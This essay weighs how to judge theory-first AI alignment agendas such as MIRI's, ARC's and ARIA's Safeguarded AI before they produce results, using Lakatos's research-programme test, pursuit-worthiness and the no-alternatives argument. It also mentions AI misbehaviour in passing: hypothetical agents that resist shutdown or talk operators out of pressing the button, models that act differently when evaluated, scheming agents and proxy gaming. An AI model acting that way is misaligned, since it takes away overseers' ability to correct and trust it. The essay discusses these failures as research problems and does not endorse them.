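# Judging ambitious theory-first AI alignment agendas before they produce results

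## What theory-first alignment agendas are and why they are judged early

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users want. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they pick something they can measure, such as the ratings people give to a model's answers, and train the system to score well on it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and this stand-in, the proxy. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) recounts an experiment that shows this gap. A search algorithm tasked with making an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The result was harmless, but a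 system more capable than its makers could find similar shortcuts that do great damage.

Most alignment research today is experimental. Researchers change how they train a model, test it, and change the training again. Nobody knows yet how far the results generalize. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of large language models, describes current methods as effective in practice but fragile in theory, and treats it as an open question whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable. A theory-first agenda is a research plan that instead seeks a mathematical or conceptual solution before anyone builds it or tests it on real AI systems.

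Soares and Fallenstein defend this order of work with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play in principle, by describing chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too big to build, so Shannon had not written a usable chess program, but programmers now knew what calculation their shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similarly precise statement of the problem that a safe AI system should solve, and a reason to believe that a particular system solves it. The reason has to wait until the system exists, but they argue that the problem can be stated before then.

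Three agendas of this kind have enough history to examine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, set out to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making in complete mathematical form. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), also a non-profit, wants to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation and use those explanations to find and remove dangerous behaviour. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. All three also do some practical work, so "theory-first" is a matter of degree. ARC acknowledges that theory lets researchers consider many ideas quickly but may miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models.

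### Five kinds of condition

A theory-first agenda delivers what it promises only if several conditions hold, which are easier to see in an invented example. Suppose five mathematicians start the Off-Switch Project. They want a training procedure and a proof that any AI system trained with it will shut down when its operators press a button, and will have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. This aim comes from a real open problem on Soares and Fallenstein's list. The mathematicians ask for ten years of salaries.

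A theory-first agenda can succeed only if someone can find the theory. The Off-Switch theorem may be false, or it may be true but take sixty years to prove. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director that year, separates these two kinds of doubt. It calls it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable. Sometimes a plan is too vague for such estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC's Michael Winer, lists five ingredients for ARC's method. One, which Winer marks as optional, is a tool for telling whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. Winer concedes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

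The theory must also apply to the AI systems that companies actually build. Suppose the mathematicians prove their theorem for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and know exactly what the button does. Commercial systems are large neural networks that fit neither description, so the proof would be correct but useless for them. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, a review of the case for MIRI's agenda, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish between a theory that lets people build at least one advanced AI system they understand and a theory that lets them predict the behavior of any AI system. The first is easier to achieve, but it helps only if developers choose to build that kind of system. The second would cover whatever they build but may not be achievable.

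These agendas also face a deadline, which shifts with AI progress. The Off-Switch proof would come too late if it arrived two years after companies released systems that can keep their operators away from the button. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that their research would help whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for human-level general AI was nine years. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports growing pessimism that technical research will produce results in time unless policy gives the field longer. But faster AI progress also helps the theorists, because language models can increasingly automate parts of their work, as Christiano reports of ARC.

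The result helps only if developers use it. If the Off-Switch procedure added 50% to the cost of training a model, a company racing its rivals might refuse to use it, and the theorem would not protect anyone from that company's systems. Researchers call this extra cost an alignment tax, and Winer counts on ARC's being "manageable". Safeguarded AI had a more demanding condition, since it hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", frameworks whose safety others can verify. By May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this was less likely than before, and the programme had turned towards making society more resilient.

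The last condition is that no easier method makes the theory unnecessary. If a simple monitoring program catches every attempt to tamper with the button, nobody needs the proof. Christiano guesses that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the other 70–80% of cases they could work in principle, though developers might still apply them badly. In replies to readers of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that one of the main arguments against joining ARC is that a technical person could instead push existing methods further. Another alternative is to have AI do the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with people to research how to align the next. Under that plan, an AI might prove the Off-Switch theorem in an afternoon. But the plan requires a first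 agent that is not scheming, and Soares and Fallenstein had warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is.

Some of the conditions for an agenda's success can be alternatives, so not all of them have to hold. Rice and Manheim write the case for MIRI's agenda as a logical expression with two requirements: AI safety matters, and safety research on ordinary machine learning is unlikely to succeed. If both hold, any one of three routes is enough: an imprecise theory of rationality might already help, a precise one might exist and help with building a safe system, or a precise theory might predict the behaviour of arbitrary agents. Extra routes make success more likely, but extra requirements make it less likely, which is why Rice and Manheim call a plan weaker the more assumptions it needs.

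### Probabilities and payoffs

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, that expresses how likely something is. Anyone can check a probability about dice by throwing them many times and counting the results. A research agenda runs only once, so a probability about it expresses somebody's confidence, which others can judge by checking that person's record. About one in ten of the things a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

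A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Developers may have only a 6% chance of ever adopting the Off-Switch procedure, mostly because it will probably never exist. Given a finished proof that covers their own models, the chance might be 60%. When multiplying the probabilities of each condition to estimate full success, the right figure is 60%, because the 6% already includes the doubt about the proof and using it would count that doubt twice.

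Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of £100 has an expected value of £10. A project that will probably fail can therefore still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time and estimates that, with smaller benefits included, its next few years of work would reduce risk by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. A reduction of 0.4 percentage points is large if the danger is the loss of human control over AI. But the estimate is a guess by the person who leads the project, and it is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish a risk of 19.6% from one of 19.9%.

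An agenda can have three kinds of benefits. It can achieve its full goal, which for the Off-Switch Project means having the procedure and its proof in use. It can produce a useful intermediate result on the way to that goal, such as an exact definition of "accepts shutdown" that testers can apply to existing models even if nobody ever proves anything about training. It can also produce a by-product that is useful even if the main goal fails, such as a theorem that economists use to study contracts.

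People disagree about how much the lesser payoffs are worth. MIRI's researchers have argued that becoming less confused about what an agent is would help with alignment, even without a final theory. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Rice and Manheim cite, replies that an imprecise theory is too many steps removed from a working system to help. By-products are easier to defend, but Rice and Manheim, who discuss them as "incidental utility", point out that this defence gives no reason to prefer one agenda to another.

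Invented figures show how the payoffs combine. Suppose the full goal is worth 100 points, the intermediate result 10 and the by-product 1. Suppose also that the best result the Off-Switch Project achieves is the full goal with probability 5%, the intermediate result with 20%, the by-product with 50% and nothing with 25%. The expected value is 5 + 2 + 0.5, or 7.5 points, and two thirds of that comes from the least likely outcome. A sceptic who lowers the 5% to 2.5%, and adds the difference to the chance of achieving nothing, gets a total of 5 points. The two sides have very little evidence to settle their disagreement.

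### Why the judgement cannot wait

Even a cautious funder has to judge a theory-first agenda early, because researchers need salaries, and years to learn the subject, before they can prove a theorem. Refusing to fund them until then is also risky. If the Off-Switch mathematicians get no money, they will take other jobs, and a funder that changes its mind five years later may find no team to fund.

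Christiano also argues that time will be short if existing methods break down. Even a successful effort to delay dangerous AI would probably gain months or years, not decades, and immediate threats would take up much of the attention available in that time, so thinking done beforehand would be very valuable. Soares and Fallenstein argued similarly in 2014 that early work may turn out to be irrelevant, but that making no preparations is the larger risk. This is a good argument for starting some work early, but it doesn't favor any particular agenda. Soares and Fallenstein close by calling for work on the problem whether or not it follows their own path.

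The measures funders usually use to judge research are of little help in the meantime. A theory has no product until somebody applies it. Citations are also a poor guide. According to Rice and Manheim, no academic discipline has embraced or fully evaluated MIRI's line of work, which falls between philosophy, mathematics and computer science. Much of the argument over such agendas happens in forum threads that no citation index covers. We would therefore expect few citations even for a good theory, if no academic's job includes reading it, so a low count is not enough to identify a bad one.

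Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, can mislead. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked those quantities, so a model can look safer merely because it is bigger. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's press release, published by AAP, warns that some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

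Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. *Safetywashing* calls alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research and wants empirical measurement in its place. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that alignment depends more on clear concepts and sound reasoning than on benchmark performance. Better measurement would certainly help with existing models, but the harder disagreement is about models that do not exist yet. The forum essay *Disagreements about Alignment* observes that in most sciences, rival frameworks predict different results and researchers run experiments to test them. Rival alignment agendas often differ only in what they predict about systems more capable than any available. Researchers also disagree about how much today's systems can teach us about those more capable ones, with answers ranging from "nearly everything" to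 "nothing".

### The funder's question and the researcher's

A funder has to decide how much money to give and when to reassess. The funder can use a checkpoint, which is a result named in advance, with a date, whose arrival or absence should change the assessment. A researcher has to decide whether to work on the agenda for years, and can't divide those years among many agendas as a funder can divide money. Suppose a funder backs ten agendas that each have a one in ten chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. (Real agendas share a deadline, so the true figure would be lower.) A researcher who joins one of the ten still faces a 90% chance that it fails. Christiano calls ARC a gamble, and adds that some gambles would succeed if every project with similar resources were as promising. That is more reassuring for the field as a whole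 than for an individual researcher.

Money is also easier to redirect than training. When AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, the agency shifted £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building verification tools. A researcher can't redirect three years of specialised training that way. The researcher therefore has to ask questions that hardly concern the funder: what else they could be doing, how well the work suits them, and whether the skills would be useful elsewhere if the theory failed.

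Funders and people considering a job at ARC both need to know what would make them stop. ARC's general plan is to continue with theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about their tractability or grows enough to branch out, but outsiders cannot check how pessimistic ARC is. In 2026, Christiano gave a firmer criterion, telling a reader of *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it does not scale as well as the training process itself. The post also says that if the whole bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months. A funder could write a test like that into a grant, and someone who takes a job at ARC might lose a year instead of a decade if the bet fails.

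## Lakatos's test for research programmes

ARC could name a test that it might fail within a year. Most theories can't be tested that quickly, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about when researchers should give one up. Karl Popper argued that scientists should make bold claims, test them and drop the ones that fail. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, admired Popper but thought that good scientists rarely behaved like this. In a 1970 paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he points out that astronomers knew for 85 years that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory before they counted it as a refutation. Their delay was defensible, because a failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but the cause may be the theory, the telescope or a planet that nobody has seen yet.

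Anyone can therefore save a theory by changing some other assumption. Lakatos accepted this and asked which changes are respectable. He judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, by how each version differed from the one before.

### Core, belt and plan

A programme's hard core is the set of claims its members refuse to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt around the core consists of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number and shape of the planets or the way air bends starlight. When a prediction fails, members change the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos calls this rule the negative heuristic (a heuristic is a guide to research). The positive heuristic is a rough plan for developing the belt that sets out which models to build and in what order.

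Newton began with a single planet and a fixed sun, both treated as points. His own third law ruled this out, because the planet must pull back on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored their pull on each other. Next he replaced the points with balls, which raised mathematical difficulties that, by Lakatos's account, delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. He then let the balls spin, and after that he added forces between the planets. He started to look anxiously at the observations only at that stage, and went on to planets that bulge. He made none of the early changes because an observation had contradicted his model. He knew his first models were false and knew roughly what would replace them.

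From outside, a theory-first alignment agenda can look much like Newton's early work. If the mathematicians of the Off-Switch Project spent their first years on agents with a fixed list of actions, they could fairly call this a temporary simplification, like Newton's fixed sun, but people with no prospect of success could say the same.

Lakatos calls a research programme progressive if it makes both theoretical and empirical progress, and degenerating otherwise. It makes theoretical progress if every new version predicts some fact that nobody would have expected without it, and empirical progress if at least some of those predictions come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of his favourite examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution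 would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia instead, they explained why afterwards, but their explanation led to no successful predictions of its own.

Lakatos did not demand a confirmed prediction at every step. Anyone can check at once, by logic, whether a new version of a theory claims more than the old one, but confirming the additional claims can take indefinitely long. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules lagged behind a rival for decades, until 1905, when it explained the jittering of tiny particles in water. Lakatos therefore wanted scientists to shelter a young programme from established rivals "for a while", provided it would look progressive if the rivals did not exist. In his view, scientists have good reason to reject a programme only when a rival explains everything the programme had explained and also predicts more.

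Lakatos's best example of patience is awkward for funders. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and Prout's followers spent decades purifying their samples. The chemist Jean Stas gave up on the idea in 1860. Half a century later, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights, which no chemical method of the time could separate, and Prout's idea became central to atomic physics. Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to eliminate the programme. But the solution came from a different programme, and Prout's followers never thought of separating atoms by physical means such as centrifuges. A foundation that paid for purer chemicals in 1860 would have backed a largely correct idea but contributed almost nothing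 to its eventual success.

### "Why not wait a little longer?"

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos who distrusted all fixed rules in science, attacked the test's lack of a time limit in the same Lakatos and Musgrave volume. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance, so without a deadline nobody knows when to apply the test, and it has no practical force. But Lakatos had criticised Popper for rejecting theories too early, and the same complaint applies to any deadline Lakatos might set: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

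Lakatos replied in a 1971 paper, now part of his *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it. Lakatos wrote that "it is perfectly rational to play a risky game", as long as the players do not deceive themselves about the risk. They must not deny the programme's poor record, and the records of both rivals must always be public. But he thought that people who stay could mostly do so only in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers, which will tend to restate old positions or explain away contrary evidence, and research foundations should refuse them money. In a footnote he conceded that such decisions take common sense and that there must be a way to appeal them.

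This position is coherent for a researcher, and close to Christiano's description of ARC as a gamble, but it is less satisfactory for a funder. Lakatos claimed to be giving no advice, yet "refuse the money" is advice, and a foundation can follow it only once it knows which programmes are degenerating. Feyerabend asked when anyone would know that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos threatened in later letters to take Feyerabend to pieces but did not develop a counterargument in them, and it calls the problem still open.

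A confident verdict on a research programme can be wrong, as one from Lakatos's own circle was. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active collaboration, argued that the attempt to explain differences in average IQ between groups by their environments was a degenerating programme. Its rival explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that IQ scores had risen massively between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme overtook its rival. A foundation that had followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 would have stopped funding the environmental programme before this happened.

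The reply is still somewhat useful to a funder, who has an easier question to answer than a philosopher does. Feyerabend is right that no date can prove a theory finished, but a foundation does not need that proof. Its grants end anyway, and at each renewal it has to decide only whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A somewhat arbitrary deadline is normal in a budget, even though it would be a serious defect in a theory of scientific rationality. A public score helps with the renewal decision. If the Off-Switch mathematicians publish every January what they expect to prove that year, and every December what they proved, the foundation can compare their record with those of other applicants.

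How strictly a funder should apply the score depends on how many other funders the field has. A programme that one foundation wrongly drops can find money elsewhere if many foundations support the science, but in a small field with few backers, a single refusal may end the work permanently. Rejection by journals would matter less in alignment than Lakatos supposed, because alignment forums have no editors to reject a paper.

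### Stagnant programmes

Some programmes stop producing confirmed predictions through no fault of their own. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a neutral third category for them, between progressive and degenerating. A stagnant programme meets four criteria:

- Confirmation has been missing for so long that researchers in the field see a crisis. Branahl sets no universal figure, but offers the remaining lifetime of the people who formulated the theory as a conservative one.
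- No competing programme is doing better.
- The obstacle is a limit on what people can currently build, afford or understand. It is not an error in the theory or a badly posed question.
- The subject matters enough that researchers still want to put serious effort into it.

The examples come from fundamental physics. Since the 1970s physicists have proposed at least a hundred theories that go beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, and no experiment has confirmed any of them. Some of the particles these theories predict would appear only at energies about a hundred billion times higher than today's colliders reach. The planned successor to the largest collider might reach energies ten times higher in about forty years. Quantum gravity, the attempt to unite Einstein's theory of gravitation with quantum theory, is even harder to test, because physicists have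 no widely accepted idea for an experiment.

Branahl does, however, count supersymmetry, a popular extension of the Standard Model, as degenerating. Experiments have excluded many versions of it at energies that colliders can reach. Other puzzles in these fields may be pseudo-problems, which have no solution because there is nothing to explain. Johannes Kepler tried to derive the planets' distances from the sun by nesting regular solids inside one another, but the distances are an accident of how the solar system formed. A theorist who asks what a neural network "really wants" could be making the same mistake.

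Researchers with theory-first alignment agendas have an excuse similar to the physicists', since the AI systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Their agendas do less well on the other criteria. They compete with existing experimental methods. If those methods break down on more capable systems, they were solving a different problem, but nobody can yet show whether they will break down. The criterion of importance is little help to a foundation, because Branahl takes continued funding as one sign of importance, so a funder could justify each grant by pointing to the previous one. Physicists can also tolerate stagnation better, because they can wait a century for a bigger collider. If work on the Off-Switch proof stagnates until after dangerous systems arrive, the project has failed, even if the mathematicians are not to blame.

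### Progress without predictions

Lakatos's test applies to programmes that aim to predict facts. The Off-Switch Project aims to prove a theorem and build a procedure, so it has no equivalent of predicting a comet's return. Its hard core might be the claim that accepting shutdown is a property that mathematicians can define and training can guarantee. Its protective belt would hold the simplifying assumptions about agents and buttons.

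Lakatos had already judged work of this sort, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two of his cases. One is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to use a logic of probability to show how far observations support a scientific theory. Each attempt raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still. Carnap's followers solved enough of them to feel busy, but they ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos therefore compared the problems a programme solves with the one it started from. A programme can acceptably drift to a more important problem, but it degenerates when it solves less interesting problems than the original. In the worst case, it solves only problems it created itself. The criterion is usable, but people will disagree about what is interesting, and most philosophers at the time thought Carnap had won his argument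 with Popper.

The other case is a formula about solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A picture frame, which has a hole through the middle, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A mathematician can respond by restricting the formula to solids without holes. This saves the formula, but the mathematician now claims less and has excluded some solids that satisfy the formula, such as a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, which gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Someone who adds a restriction like this after every exception will end up claiming only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds, which is trivially true.

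A better response is to look for a relation that also covers solids with holes. Mathematicians found that V − E + F = 2 − 2h, where h is the number of holes through the solid, as long as no single face has a hole in it. This formula covers the picture frame, for which h is 1 and V − E + F is 0.

Mathematics can make theoretical progress without data, as long as each theorem covers more than the last or needs weaker assumptions. Suppose the Off-Switch team first proves its result for agents with ten possible actions, then for agents with any number, then for agents that are unsure what the button does. That series resembles Newton's successive models of the planets, and a competent reader can verify the progress as soon as the proofs exist. But theorems about imaginary agents may become more and more general without ever coming closer to describing a neural network.

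So a judge should also want a counterpart to empirical progress, some success that the theorists did not build in themselves. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed a rule for what counts as new. A fact that everyone already knew can count if no rival predicts it and the theorists did not devise their core to explain it. By this rule, general relativity gets full credit for Mercury's orbit, because Einstein designed the theory to solve other problems and it unexpectedly explained the orbit too.

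By the same reasoning, a theorem deserves credit when it solves a problem it was not designed for. Suppose the Off-Switch team's definition of accepting shutdown, written for a single agent with a single button, also turns out to settle when an agent will build the same button into its successors. If the team added no assumptions to get this result, the definition has probably captured something real. An unplanned use in economics would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the mathematics is good but not that it fits AI. Lakatos did give programmes credit for the mathematics they inspired, but his example was the calculus that Newton and his followers developed, and Newton's programme could not have succeeded without it.

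A correct prediction about a trained network would be better still. Suppose the theory implies that networks will learn to protect themselves from the shutdown button if the penalty for tampering during training is below a certain threshold, but not if it is above. The team publishes the threshold, and someone else trains the networks and finds that it is correct. This would count for a lot if researchers without the theory would have guessed a different number or no threshold at all. Predicting only that some networks will resist shutdown would count for nothing, because everyone expects that. For a project that builds tools, the nearest equivalent is a tool that works on a task its makers never tuned it for.

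### A rescue or a change of plan

If a research programme makes no predictions, its researchers can hide failure by changing its goal. Lakatos calls a change ad hoc when it has one of three faults, and the Off-Switch team could commit a version of each. Suppose a tester finds a trained agent that never touches the button but talks its operators out of pressing it.

The team could redefine "accepting shutdown" to mean only that the agent leaves the button alone. The theorem would still hold but guarantee less, like the formula that no longer covers picture frames. This is Lakatos's first fault, a change with no new content. Alternatively, the team could announce a more ambitious theorem that covers persuasion, fail to prove it, and announce another the following year. Each announcement would add new content, but none of it would ever be proved. Or the team could add clauses against persuasion,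 then bribery, then flattery, as testers discover each trick. Lakatos would object even if every clause worked, because the clauses follow from no plan and don't help predict the next trick. Max Planck felt the same about his own 1900 formula for the radiation of hot bodies, which he regarded as arbitrary.

Changing a goal is not bad in itself, as Newton's succession of models shows. To tell an honest change from an attempt to rescue a failing agenda, a funder can start by asking whether the researchers foresaw it. Newton could have listed his simplifications in advance, and so can an applicant. A later change that removes one of them is part of the plan. An unforeseen change deserves more questions. Lakatos required a new theory to account for the successes of the old one, and a new goal should similarly keep what the old work achieved and explain why it stopped. For example, a team might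 prove that no training procedure that looks only at an agent's behaviour can guarantee shutdown, and then turn to methods that inspect the network's internals. The theorem is an achievement of the old work and explains why the team changed direction.

The new goal should also come with a new, dated checkpoint that the work could fail. If a funder sees that every revision postpones the date and removes a way to fail, the team is rescuing the agenda from failure. Someone outside the team should want the new problem solved. Otherwise the work may drift, as Carnap's did with urns, into problems that interest only the people working on them.

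If AI advances faster than expected, a team's most responsible choice may be to drop a ten-year proof for a two-year monitoring tool, but that is not a success for the theory. When researchers abandon the hard core itself, the funder has a new programme to judge, and the old one's record should not count in its favour. ARC and ARIA have both changed their goals, so the distinction matters for real grants.

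All these questions assume that the funder knows what the core and the plan are. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, lists identifying them among the method's unsolved problems, and notes that Lakatos admitted that historians can identify the core and the positive heuristic only with hindsight, and even then need rules to stop them choosing whatever suits their story. Prout, for example, never wrote down the programme that Lakatos credits him with. He denied that there were any exceptions, and claimed that the atomic weight of chlorine was exactly 36, when careful measurement gives about 35.5.

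Unlike a historian, a funder can ask applicants to write down their hard core and their plan. Some will not be able to. Lakatos thought that a hard core forms slowly, through trial and error, so a young agenda may simply not have one yet. Winer admits that nobody has turned one of ARC's hopes into a well-defined conjecture, which suggests that parts of ARC's plan are still at that stage.

### Before there are results

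Once an agenda has gone through two or three versions, a judge can apply much of Lakatos's test without waiting for the final theorem. The judge can check whether the assumptions are getting weaker, whether the team follows its own plan and whether it learns from its failures. Repeated changes made just to rescue the theory are a good reason to stop funding the agenda, even if nobody can prove the theory false.

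A good score is harder to use, because Lakatos did not establish a principle connecting high scores with truth, and he acknowledged that his rules would be a mere game without one. He also thought that nobody can predict how a programme will grow. A progressive record is therefore no basis for estimating whether or when the Off-Switch theorem will be proved, or for thinking that a company would adopt the result. Nor does it settle pursuit-worthiness, which is how much reason there is to work on an idea, as distinct from believing it, because that also depends on how valuable success would be.

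The test can't score a proposal for a first grant, because Lakatos insisted that only a series of theories can be progressive or degenerating, and a new proposal offers only one. The funder can make a later score possible by asking the applicants to write down their core, the simplifications they intend to remove and the results they expect by the end of the grant.

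## Reasons to fund an unconfirmed theory

A funder can ask whether a theory is worth pursuing even with only a first proposal to judge. In 1977, the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan separated this question from whether the theory is true. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means spending effort to develop it, test it and apply it to new cases. Christiano pursues ARC's most ambitious goals in this sense, without expecting to reach them.

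Scientists often pursue theories they have not confirmed, and even some they know to be inaccurate. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, mention Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, which researchers know to be a gross distortion and still find worth exploring. Scientists also accept weaker arguments for pursuing an idea than for believing it. For example, an analogy with the history of computer chess can be a respectable reason to try an approach to AI alignment, even though it proves nothing about alignment, provided nobody later cites it as evidence that the approach will succeed.

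### What makes an idea worth the work

Laudan himself measured a theory's promise by how quickly it had recently solved problems. Duerr and Fischer object that general relativity would have failed this test. After a productive first decade, work on the theory stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived. A low rate may only mean that few people are working on a theory. Laudan could answer that a high rate is one good reason to pursue a theory, not a requirement, but then his measure doesn't help us judge slow theories. It also can't be applied to a new agenda, which has no record of solving problems.

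Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh costs against benefits. They follow the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that hypotheses come in great numbers and each one is very costly to test. On this view, a less likely idea can deserve to be tested first. The Off-Switch Project would take 600 months of work for perhaps a 5% chance of success. If a student has a different idea for proving the same theorem, with only a 2% chance of success, but can test it within a month, a funder should pay the student first.

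An idea can also be worth pursuing because we would learn from its failure. Physicists expected to learn a lot from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out, and Duerr and Fischer call such arguments "no-lose theorems". The Off-Switch mathematicians could similarly claim that a disproof of their theorem would be as instructive as a proof, but a search for a proof can go on for ten years and produce neither. A funder should ask how likely the team is to get any clear answer. It may be wiser to fund a smaller question first, such as whether the theorem holds for agents with only three possible actions, if a computer can settle it by checking every case.

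Philosophers disagree about how to weigh a project's merits against its drawbacks. Nyrup, in a thesis that also builds on Peirce, develops formal models of the decision. Duerr and Fischer doubt that it usually reduces to a calculation, and they accept that competent judges can rationally disagree. They also criticise a 2022 proposal by DiMarco and Khalifa, which uses obligations and prohibitions that depend on what the scientists are capable of. Duerr and Fischer reply that most projects have both merits and drawbacks, so these duties rarely settle which of two projects to choose. They treat a missing skill as just another drawback, since people can spend resources to acquire it. That seems right for a funder with plenty of time, but an alignment funder may not have enough time to train anyone.

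Duerr and Fischer measure benefits by the qualities philosophers traditionally want in a theory, such as accuracy, explanatory power, simplicity and the ability to suggest further ideas. They deliberately set aside real decision-makers' other goals, which come first for an alignment funder. For example, a simple, deep theory of shutdown would do well on all of these qualities even if it arrived forty years too late.

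### When nobody knows a rival

A defender of a theory-first agenda can also argue that nobody knows another approach that would work on AI far more capable than people. Some physicists make a similar argument for string theory, which no current experiment can test. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved that, under certain assumptions, an unsuccessful search for alternatives does raise the probability that a theory is "empirically adequate", meaning it agrees with all past and future observations.

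A rival, in their sense, must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions. A new value for one parameter does not make a new theory. Nobody knows how many rivals exist, and the proof works through that unknown number. If there were many, researchers would probably have found one by now, so a failed search suggests that there are few. And if there are few, researchers had fewer chances to pick a wrong theory. The proof needs five assumptions:

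- The failed search bears on the theory only through the number of rivals. Someone who already knew that number would learn nothing more about the theory from the search.
- The number of rivals is independent of the difficulty of finding them, which includes the researchers' skill and resources.
- At a given difficulty, extra rivals never make a failed search more likely. With a given number of rivals, extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
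- Extra rivals never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
- For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

The proof compares every pair of possible numbers of rivals. For each pair, it multiplies two differences: how much more likely the theory is to be adequate with fewer rivals, and how much more likely the search is to fail with fewer rivals. The third and fourth assumptions ensure that neither difference is negative, and the fifth ensures that both are positive for at least one pair. The products therefore add up to more than zero, which means the failed search raises the theory's probability. The result still holds if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

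The theorem does not establish how large the increase is, and an invented example shows why the size matters. A theory is equally likely to have no rivals or five. It has an 80% chance of being adequate if it has no rivals and a 20% chance if it has five, so its overall chance starts at 50%. The problem is also equally likely to be easy or hard. If five rivals exist, a search misses all of them 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. If researchers search and find no rivals, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 50% to 60%, but the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to about 63%.

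Dawid and colleagues concede that a failed search for rival theories may support the claim that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many people have looked. If so few have tried that they would miss all five rivals 95% of the time, however hard the problem is, their failure raises the theory's probability only to about 51%.

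The philosopher Tushar Menon objects that the no alternatives argument has a significant effect only if people start with implausible, "gerrymandered" probabilities for the number of rival theories. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field, which particle physics may be. Since the 1980s, its researchers had trusted the general mechanism behind the Higgs boson because they saw no alternative, and their field had a long record of correct predictions. If similar theories have repeatedly succeeded, rivals to theories of that type are probably scarce. Alignment theory has no such record. Dawid and colleagues see the same obstacle to using their argument in philosophy, where theories have no history of empirical tests.

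The claim that no other approach to alignment exists is literally false, since *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists 21 research areas. The claim has to be that none of the others would work on systems far beyond human level. Open Philanthropy takes seriously the possibility that no approach "currently under discussion" would work on such systems, but that includes the favoured one. Another problem is that Dawid and colleagues start with a theory that already meets the requirements and fits the data. The Off-Switch mathematicians are still looking for theirs, so they would be comparing one unfinished plan with others.

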